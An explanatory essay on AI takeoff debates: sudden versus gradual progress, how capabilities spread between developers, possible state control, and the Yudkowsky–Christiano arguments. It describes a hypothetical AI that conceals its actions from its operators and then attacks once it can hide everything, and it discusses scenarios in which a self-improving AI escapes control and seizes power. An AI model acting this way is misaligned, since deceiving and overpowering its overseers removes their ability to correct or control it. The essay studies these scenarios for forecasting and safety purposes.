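# Sudden breakthrough or gradual progress in AI, and how quickly advances spread

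## Two pictures of how advanced AI arrives

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Several companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them, are trying to build one, and many researchers expect systems far more capable than people to follow. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Forecasters have long argued about when takeoff will begin. They also disagree about its shape: whether AI will get there in one leap or in many steps, and whether one group or many will have the most capable systems when it does. Those systems, together with the developers who make them, form what the field calls the frontier. (The public frontier is narrower, since it leaves out whatever developers have not released.)

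Two pictures run through the argument. Few people hold either of them whole, but many forecasts borrow heavily from one or the other.

### The two pictures

In a rough version of the sudden picture, a team at one company tries a new training method, and within weeks its model does AI research better than the company's whole staff. The company tells the government. Officials see the model as a weapon as much as a product, so they classify the work and move it to a guarded site, much as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. The researchers stop publishing. Rivals notice but cannot tell what the method was, and while they guess, the project's systems design better systems. Two years later, one state has cyberweapons and military planning that no other state can counter, and it uses them to impose its terms on other states.

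In the gradual picture, a company releases a model somewhat better than its last one. Two competitors match it by summer, and by winter a developer in another country has published a model about as good that anyone can download. Later advances spread the same way, and the leader changes now and then. Eventually the models take over most programming, then much of laboratory science, and nobody can name the month in which AGI arrived. Governments buy the models, regulate them and worry about them, but the companies still decide what to build.

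According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI used to expect a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now regards the first AGI as "one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". When it held the earlier view, OpenAI thought the only way to practise for that moment was to treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, so it at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now releases systems as it develops them and learns from how people use and misuse them.

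The two pictures also rest on different ideas of what AGI would be. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that governments will fight to keep AGI from everyone else if it is a single oracle and army that completes any task on command. But if AGI is more like "intelligence on tap", which thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and knowledge, a government can protect its military uses of AGI without owning the industry that supplies them.

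### The four questions inside them

Each picture combines answers to four questions: whether AI capability increases suddenly, whether an advance spreads to rivals, who controls the work, and whether a lead gives its holder power.

A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. By that measure, chess programs jumped a bit over five years in 2007. The sudden picture requires a jump that is broad as well as large, because a model that abruptly masters one narrow skill is still held back by its other weaknesses. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on this point when judging which surprises developers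 could tolerate.

Diffusion is the spread of an advance from the developer that made it to other developers, and the lag is the time a follower takes to reach the leader's level. Government control needs a threshold, because governments fund, regulate and buy many things they do not run. *Will the US government control the first AGI* sets it at the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. A state project, which a government owns or directs, would normally meet that threshold, while a company with a large defence contract would not. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

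The answers are connected. A sudden jump gives one developer a lead, which it has reason to hide, and a hidden lead of great military value attracts a government. AI Impacts adds that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, treats the speed of takeoff, its smoothness and the number of actors at the front as separate properties, but notes that a fast takeoff more easily leaves one actor ahead. These connections are only tendencies, and any of them can fail to hold.

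Gradual progress in AI could lead to state control without any sudden breakthrough. For example, models might improve at their usual pace until they can reliably break into power grids. A government might then decide that no company should own such models and merge the laboratories into one agency.

Or a jump occurs and rivals copy it at once, because the new idea fits in a paragraph and the news that it works tells everyone where to look. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, give a small taste of this. OpenAI had told senior US officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, The Washington Times (2025) reported, before the Chinese company DeepSeek became the first developer outside the United States to replicate the advance. (Whether reasoning models broke the earlier trend is a separate matter.)

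Gradual progress without wide sharing is just as easy to imagine. Leading companies might stop publishing, keep their best models for their own research and buy most of the available chips. They would improve steadily but faster than their followers, so the gap would widen every year without a sudden breakthrough. A company might also make a major breakthrough and keep it, either because officials do not understand what it has or because they lack the legal means to take it.

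How much power an advance brings does not depend only on how suddenly it arrives. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of rifles, which improved slightly each decade with no surprising development but still gave nations rich enough to manufacture them a large advantage over those that were not. *International security*, an OpenAI paper, gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant navigation. It let ships fix their longitude precisely, and nations that had been safe from European navies soon were not. The paper's closest parallel for AI is the start of the Cold War, when a range of new technologies forced states to rethink their security. Conversely, a secret state project could leap ahead and gain little. If its system designed a superb missile defence that took factories eight years to build, rivals would have that long to find an answer.

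### Continuity and speed

Progress in AI is continuous if it stays roughly in line with earlier trends, even when those trends are steep. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images. They made poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power. These improvements came quickly, but no project leapt ahead of the others.

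The confusion matters when companies use the word "continuous" to reassure. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes the race to build superintelligence, criticizes OpenAI for this in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. OpenAI presents a continuous world as one in which society can adapt step by step, yet it also expects a future more different from today than today is from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The researcher objects that predicting a drastic change does not make it safe. That seems right, though the researcher also reads OpenAI as forecasting centuries of change in a few years, when OpenAI said only that the change would begin in that time.

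Whether progress looks gradual also depends on whether it is measured against inputs or time. In its plan, Google DeepMind assumes that general capability will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but explicitly makes no such assumption about calendar time. The difference would matter most in recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose a laboratory's methods double in efficiency for every thousand researcher-years of work, and it employs a thousand researchers, so efficiency doubles once a year. If AI systems then add the work of nine thousand more researchers, and the same relation between effort and results holds, efficiency will double ten times in the next year, a gain of about a thousandfold.

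Plotted against research effort, those ten doublings exactly follow the earlier trend, but plotted against time they look like a sudden jump. AI Impacts, which counts in years of past progress, would record a jump, while Google DeepMind's assumption would still hold. (The real gain would probably be smaller, since experiments need chips as well as researchers.) Two people can therefore agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it is continuous. The everyday use of "jump" adds to the confusion. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes progress over the years mainly to growing computing power, and expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" if development stays on its current path. Those jumps are large gains along a trend, which is not what forecasters mean by a discontinuity.

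### Diffusion and adoption

There is similar confusion about whether AI diffuses fast or slowly. Both claims are often true, because people use "diffusion" for two processes. The kind that matters for a race is the spread of AI from one developer to another. The other is adoption, the spread of a technology's use through the economy, government and armed forces. A rival laboratory may match a model in months, while hospitals take ten years to build it into their work.

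Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will behave like other powerful technologies. They use "diffusion" to mean adoption, and they expect it to be slow. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that impacts will be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: models are developed, products are built from them, users learn to use them, and organisations and laws change to allow full use. Even the simplest stage can be slow. By their account, hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after the first release, until OpenAI's GPT-5 began switching them on automatically. Air traffic control is an extreme case, since it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

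Some adoption is fast, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI and finds that its use has spread faster in some places than that of many earlier technologies. But reorganising a ministry around AI takes much longer than opening an account, and that kind of adoption has more bearing on whether a lead turns into power.

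*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods, which over time raise the performance a developer gets for the same spending on computing power. The access effect is that a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets more performance for a fixed budget, so the biggest spenders still reach new levels first. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling. Otherwise, a capability can spread to dozens of developers while the leader stays as far ahead as before.

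### What goes into a model, and what a rival can copy

How quickly an advance spreads depends on what it consists of. Modern AI models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together store what the model has learned. In pre-training, developers show the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automated check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

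The ingredients are data, algorithms and training compute (the total calculation used to train a model), along with people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates how easily the holder of each can keep others from using it (last column below).

| Ingredient or product | What it is | How a rival gets it | Ease of keeping others out |
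|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculation on specialised chips | Buys or rents chips of its own | High |
| Data | The examples a model learns from | Collects, buys or generates similar data | Medium |
| Algorithms | The methods and code for training | Reads a paper, hires someone, or rediscovers them | Low |
| Talent | Researchers and engineers | Hires them or trains its own | Medium |
| Finished model | The weights | Downloads them after a release, or steals them | Medium |

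Unlike a chip, which two users cannot run at full capacity at once, a method can be used by any number of people at the same time. Once published, it costs almost nothing to copy. Even in the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Developers can refuse to publish, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* expected frontier companies to share less about their methods. But that secrecy lasts only until someone leaves for a competitor, a hacker breaks in, or another team has the same idea.

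A company can choose to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that outsiders can then also modify and adapt the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Even if a model stays on its developer's servers, a rival can train a "student" model to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. This can require few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because the student learns from a stronger model, distillation alone cannot take it past the frontier. By Pachocki's account, preventing distillation was a secondary reason OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first reasoning models from users.

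The value of a copy depends on what the copier still lacks. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that developers make on the way to larger computers. If so, a rival that steals a method but has few chips gains rather little. Stolen weights are more dangerous because the model is already trained, and the thief needs only enough computing power to run it, which is far less than training requires.

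## The case that one project will leap ahead

People who expect one project to leap ahead mostly accept that training methods are easy to copy, and that a lead built on them therefore looks fragile. But they argue that copying takes time, and that at some point AI will improve so fast that a rival cannot make up even a week's lag.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether one AI project could leap ahead of the rest. They used the word "foom" for an AI system very quickly improving its own abilities. Hanson also expected fast change, with machine minds copied from human brains bringing a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. But by Yudkowsky's account, Hanson denied that any single system could advance faster than that economy, since each would contribute only a small part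 of the total progress.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes what he expects instead. An AI project starts a run of self-improvements that does not level off. A new insight might set it going, or somebody might spend an unprecedented amount on computing power. After anything from seconds to years the system can predict how proteins fold, which lets it design molecular machines, and from then on no rival can stop it. (Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since become good enough at the protein problem to start replacing other methods. It is a specialised program and no takeoff followed, so that step at least does not require general intelligence.)

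### A missing insight

Yudkowsky argues repeatedly in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that if general intelligence needs twenty key ideas, a system built on nineteen of them need not be 95 per cent as capable as the finished one. The paper is a written exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress. Yudkowsky points out that nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at all, even at a fifth of the speed. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI methods and still broke the trend in playing strength. If the ideas work only in combination, whoever finds the last one goes from a poor system to a powerful one.

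Christiano objects that once an industry has spent heavily on a problem, its leaders have already made the easy large gains. He puts AlphaGo's jump at a few years of progress and attributes it to a large laboratory entering a contest that individual programmers had led. AI Impacts argues that a simple missing idea would not by itself make a leap likely, because people have invented many simple things before and large jumps are still rare.

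Yudkowsky replies that the decisive system may come from an outlying part of the industry where nobody has yet spent much. There may also be no economic warning, because regulators take years to approve a self-driving car or a vaccine however fast its designers work. A company could therefore have a very powerful prototype while the economy looked normal.

One project could leap ahead with little warning, but that possibility makes the view hard to test. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicts wild events at the end and nothing unusual beforehand, and the two never settled on a good bet. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's programming model, Christiano expected its income to start small and then double every year or so. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years. They also disagreed about the recent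 past. Yudkowsky thought events from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further in his direction than he had predicted, while Christiano thought forecasts drawn from Yudkowsky's views would have been more wrong than right.

### Thresholds

A leap can begin without a sudden discovery, because a steady increase in one quantity sometimes produces an abrupt change in another. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942.

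When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Suppose each neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones. If *k* is below one, each generation is smaller than the last, and a single neutron leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons. That total is 100 when *k* is 0.99 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. If *k* is above one, the total grows without limit.

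The team raised *k* in small steps, first by adding layers of uranium and then by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. On the afternoon of 2 December Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and this time the count kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down twenty-eight minutes later, when *k* was 1.0006.

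For AI, Yudkowsky's counterpart to *k* is how much more intelligent a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above one, AI grows roughly as the world economy does, but faster, which is more or less Hanson's position. If *k* is far above one, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky notes that the almost-critical reactor came only an hour before the critical one. Similarly, a slightly worse AI may come first, but too soon before the better one to be any comfort.

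He also describes a threshold in behaviour. A system that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. A small gain in ability could therefore lead a system to attack after years of apparent good conduct.

Christiano thinks an earlier system could have done whatever the decisive system does, only more slowly. In his view, if a system can take off in a day, then a system that could take off in a month existed years earlier and would have taken off first. Yudkowsky answers that feedback loops do not behave this way, because a *k* of 1.001 produces vastly different results from a *k* of 0.999.

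The Chicago reactor gives some support to both men. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction needed them to keep going. Counting only the prompt neutrons, *k* was 0.9946. Had the prompt neutrons alone reached 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. There was therefore a range between levelling off and exploding in which the reaction grew slowly, and Fermi was careful to stay within it. In AI, the equivalent of the late neutrons is anything slow that progress depends on, such as new chip factories. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a system that improves explosively without waiting for them. Fermi could calculate *k* in advance, but nobody can do that for AI. Yudkowsky himself says he is not arguing by analogy, and the reactor is best taken as proof that smooth changes in inputs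 can have abrupt results.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Defenders of the leap cite human evolution as evidence. Human brains resemble scaled-up chimpanzee brains, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. No human ancestor gained anything from a talent for nuclear physics, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people were general enough to build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky infers that, for some possible mind designs, a small change makes the system better at nearly everything.

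Yudkowsky also argues from population genetics that intelligence did not get much harder to improve as human brains evolved. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a whole population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance and takes 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If each improvement to early human brains had brought far less benefit than the one before, brain evolution would have slowed drastically. Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing that brain size grew at a steady or even increasing rate.

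Christiano's well-known objection, from his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Evolution gradually improves the traits it selects for, but other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. Developers, by contrast, will be trying to make AI useful all along, so its usefulness should rise smoothly. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from nothing to millions overnight, but only because the chief executive had neglected something obvious.

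Yudkowsky grants that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for generality. But he thinks Christiano has only explained why evolution might be a special case, not what the curve for AI looks like. Small changes with enormous effects exist whatever evolution was selecting for, and a developer could stumble on one. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* also treats evolution as weak evidence for jumps, because a process that produces rapid change through tiny steps has probably hit a discontinuity. A commenter there defends Christiano, arguing that if evolution began selecting for intelligence only late, the record shows fast progress after a late start and no discontinuity.

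In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo splits Christiano's objection into two claims. He is 50 per cent confident in the first, that some simple change would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. He is 30 per cent confident in the second, that people will keep pursuing every simple change that makes their AI much more powerful. He calls such figures very rough.

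Ngo's doubts about chimpanzees concern why other animals have so little culture. He gives 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not directly select for it, 40 per cent to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough, and 15 per cent to cultural skills being too complex for such animals to acquire. If animals copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it survives for an average of ten links in a chain of copying, and at 95 per cent it survives for twenty. The calculation is the same as for the reactor, with accuracy in place of *k*. If Ngo is right about this, AI could also become much more useful quite abruptly as its error rate falls.

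Ngo thinks AI developers could easily repeat evolution's oversight. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave the detailed design of a modern model to an optimisation algorithm whose workings they understand poorly, and they may train on whatever is easiest to measure in the hope that other abilities follow. Evolution arrived at human intelligence in much the same way. Ngo calls Christiano's objection "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing", though working through it moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

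One reply to Ngo, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that simple changes obviously existed, because humans evolved, and that the question is whether AI developers will fail to find the equivalent changes for AI. That seems right, and evidence about chimpanzees can't settle it. Alexander also came to think that the comparison should not carry much weight.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

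People have made enormous gains from farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to use those gains to make their own brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI system could. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes four things: that the system can do better computer science than its inventors, that it can get large gains from computing power it already has or can quickly rent, that those gains continue until it is far ahead of people, and that it can then turn its intelligence into power over the physical world.

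Yudkowsky stresses quick gains because of how they compound. An investment that returns only a tenth of a per cent every hour grows more than six-thousandfold in a year if the returns are reinvested, far outpacing one that multiplies a hundredfold in a year. His argument also implies that past rates of progress are a poor guide, since they reflect the speed of human researchers. Computer chips used to double in density about every eighteen months. He asks whether the next doubling would still take eighteen months if chip designers thought a million times faster and got through a year's thinking in thirty-one seconds.

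The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) models the rate at which intelligence grows as optimisation power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). Self-improvement raises optimisation power, but recalcitrance may rise as well, and *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that returns often diminish as work on a system accumulates. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. There would need to be a specific reason to expect self-improving AI to be an exception.

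Christiano accepts that AI will improve itself in a feedback loop and disputes only how suddenly this will happen. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He imagines AI first doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months, and again after three more. Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre stage might last only a month, or an hour.

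Sudden and "continuous" takeoff are closer than they sound. If successive doublings took twelve months, then six, then three, and so on, the whole series would end within two years. Ngo remarks that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast. Christiano also allows that takeoff could be sudden if people for some reason didn't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing to.

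### Keeping the lead

Explosive growth would put one project ahead only if the others did not keep pace, and Bostrom's formula suggests how a gap could widen. Once a system supplies most of the effort that improves it, the leader's effort grows with its own system's ability, while followers have weaker systems to work with. Even if all projects follow the same growth curve, a fixed lag in time becomes a growing gap in ability. With a lag of seven days, the leader is about 1 per cent more capable if ability doubles once a year, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every day.

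Yudkowsky thinks the leader could use the same seven days to shut down or restrict its competitors. The result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power with no rivals.

One project can leap ahead only if its improvements do not leak to its rivals. Yudkowsky asks why the most advanced country does not pull ever further ahead, given that knowledge builds on knowledge, and answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at 3 per cent, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further and further behind. Much of his dispute with Hanson is about whether AI projects will be able to adopt each other's advances, as countries do, or will be cut off from them, as species are.

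AI projects would resemble species if their designs differed so much that one project's improvements were useless to another, if there were few leading projects and they published little, and if the first to reach a *k* above one used an unshared idea to get there. In Hanson's opposite case, designs converge, improvements transfer easily, and an inventor earns more by selling an improvement to thousands of buyers than by keeping it secret. Yudkowsky thinks one project could still leap ahead if the returns to an improvement were large enough. If a trick gave its finder overwhelming power within five seconds, the finder would not sell it, and no rival would discover it in that time. But he concedes that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared ideas, and that this made Hanson's outcome easier for him to imagine.

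Only some of his conditions have held since 2013. Few projects lead and they keep a good deal secret, as he expected. But today's chatbots are all closely related. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Alexander, places them on an evolutionary tree with a very recent common ancestor. An idea that improves one of them will often improve the others, which makes them more like countries than species, though a new kind of AI might change that.

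### A new method after language models

The most developed current version of this case is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes does not think that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will ever reach superintelligence, but he expects a different method to get there suddenly. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His evidence is the human brain, whose cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about a hundred million similar units. The whole design fits into a small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to it. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not found.

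He guesses that the new method could train a human-level system from scratch on a single consumer graphics card. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads the scenario *AI 2027* as requiring millions. That transition would last two years at most, and possibly less than a week. He thinks it is probably 5 to 25 years away.

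Byrnes expects an abrupt leap because the two kinds of system learn differently. LLMs imitate human writing, so they become useful early but, in his view, then run into the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It would look worthless for a long time, and by the time it reached human level, little would stop it from improving further. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low across the whole range that matters. Byrnes's leap therefore doesn't require self-improvement, which would only shorten the last part.

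Byrnes argues that such a method could exist without anyone having found it yet. He admits that technologies with huge profit potential rarely go undiscovered for long, but he names a few that did, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight, he argues, but took a great deal of work to find. He doesn't think LLMs will find the new method by themselves, and he expects them to help no more than other ordinary research tools do.

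Byrnes asks his critics what would slow a new method down after it had become impressive and before it became superintelligent. In a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter argues that inefficiency would. The first working version might need a thousand times more computation than a brain, and improving on that takes time. Developers with giant data centres would run this inefficient version anyway, perhaps combined with LLMs, and it would be doing large parts of AI research more than a year before there was a version that could run on a graphics card. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best humans. This is a good answer, and it makes Byrnes's numbers look too confident.

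Alexander's 2026 essay goes further, arguing that laboratories already have proposals for new methods and will try them if LLMs stop improving, so the next method will probably start where LLMs left off and continue at the same rate. The data centres already exist, so scaling up would be quick. But those data centres could also make a jump larger. Ngo had pointed out that if ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, an idea produces a bigger gain when it arrives late, with plentiful computing power, than when it arrives early. In that case the leap would more likely happen at a company with many chips than in Byrnes's small group.

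### Who would be ahead

Most of the people who make these arguments do not predict that the project that leaps ahead will be a government's. Yudkowsky lists a hedge fund, academia, Google and a government as candidates, and nothing in his reasoning favours a government. Byrnes expects a small research group to make the leap. He thinks that once its method became known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence, and knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only slightly.

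Such cheap training would also help followers, so the leading project in his scenario stays ahead only if it reaches superintelligence before anyone else learns what it has found. A state that wanted to take over the project would have to notice it in the same short time, while it still looked like an obscure corner of AI research. Neither Yudkowsky nor Byrnes expects the people who build such a system to control it for long, and in their main scenarios the AI ends up with the power.

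## The case that progress is gradual and shared

People who expect gradual progress think that when someone builds the most powerful AI, other developers will already have systems almost as good, and will have been using them for some time to make money or arm themselves. If so, any developer would struggle to gain a lead, and even more to keep it.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) makes the standard version of this case in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that with inventions, it is usually easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it well. If many people are trying, and the slightly worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build that version first. He concludes that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly less intelligent one that is already transforming the world, with economic growth almost as fast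 and military power almost as great as the later AI will bring.

Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that a slightly worse AI will probably come first, but does not accept that it would have nearly the same effect. Christiano defends the second claim with an argument about money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He applies the same reasoning to military power, where a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a smaller advantage, then used it to seize what the company had.

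Christiano then considers several thresholds at which AI might suddenly become powerful, and in each case he expects intermediate stages instead. One is AI becoming general enough to learn anything a person can. If generality is so useful, he argues, designers will want it early and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so AI will cross that threshold while it is still weak. Another is how quickly AI can be put to use. Today's AI takes a long time to put to work and very powerful AI will take little, so he expects the AI in between to take an intermediate amount of time. A third is full automation. By the time AI replaces the last people in a process, he argues, those people will be adding only modestly to the output of the process.

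In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano applies this reasoning to AI research. He expects AI to take over the work of improving AI when it can do that work about as fast as people can. At that point AI might take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. He asks why people would stay ahead until AI could double its capability in ten seconds. Human culture overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, without first having to become infinitely fast. His question is a good one, but it assumes that AI's speed at research rises smoothly through the human range, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure such a speed.

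The case for gradual progress depends on many people trying to advance AI and having already spent enough to make the easy gains. Christiano would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from a total of $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky thinks the essay assumes a world without secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that are knowable but not widely known. In such a world, investors fund every promising route to AGI as soon as it would be profitable. But Yudkowsky says somebody in that world would also have built mRNA vaccine factories before Covid-19, because the profits from a fast vaccine were easy to foresee. He allows that AGI could come from the part of the industry where everybody is already investing, but to him that sounds less like the history of technology he knows, in which popular forecasts were usually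 a bit off.

Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### The output-doubling test

To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano proposes a test based on world output, the total value of everything the world's economies produce. He predicts that output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will similarly come before a two-year one.

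The world economy has recently grown by 3 to 4 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Christiano therefore predicts a period of growth far above the recent rate before the economy first doubles in a single year.

Christiano's prediction rules out a leap from ordinary growth to a complete transformation, such as a jump from 3 per cent growth to 3,000 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent. Yudkowsky disagrees, and expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone and starts converting the solar system to its own purposes. If that counts as a doubling of output, he thinks it is obvious that no four-year doubling will come before it.

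But growth could speed up abruptly and still pass this test. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year for three years, then by 85 per cent in the fourth year and 100 per cent in the fifth. Output doubles over the first four years (1.03³ × 1.85 ≈ 2.02) before it doubles in a single year, so Christiano's prediction comes true. Yet anyone watching the economy would have had only about a year's warning.

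Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

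Christiano's view is usually called "slow takeoff", which can be misleading. He points out that his view implies AI will have a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems will change things before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky finds this disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. Both men can be right because they are counting from different dates.

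Economic output is also an imperfect guide to AI capability, because adoption is slow and, in Yudkowsky's view, regulation would hold back most of the gains. Christiano replies that AI could still boost factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and semiconductors, and that at least one country would probably build them. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, Christiano's prediction could fail even if capability rises as smoothly as he expects.

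The test also doesn't measure how widely developers share the gains. Christiano put Google at about 1 per cent of the US economy in 2021, and he imagines Google and its peers growing to 10 or 20 per cent. World output could double in four years while one of those companies is well ahead of the others.

A bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano also has a practical problem, because Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended. They looked for an earlier sign and came up with growth of 10 per cent in a single year. Christiano thought this very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, and agreed that such growth, if AI were clearly the cause, would look much more like the future Christiano predicted than the one he predicted himself.

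### Choosing what to measure

Yudkowsky also objects that something always looks smooth in hindsight, so however suddenly AI takes off, people will be able to find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which did not require a smaller attack with one light aircraft first. Even if there had been one, he argues, the world would not have responded in proportion. He considers world output a particularly comforting measure because it tends to return to its old path regardless of underlying changes.

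Developers can plot how well a language model predicts the next word in a text, and that measure improves quite smoothly as they add computing power. But nobody could tell from the graph in advance at what point models would start to write useful programs, and it doesn't show at what point one could escape its developer's control. Yudkowsky calls it a shell game to point to a trend that stayed smooth while the abilities people care about jumped around, and then expect everybody to believe AGI will arrive gradually.

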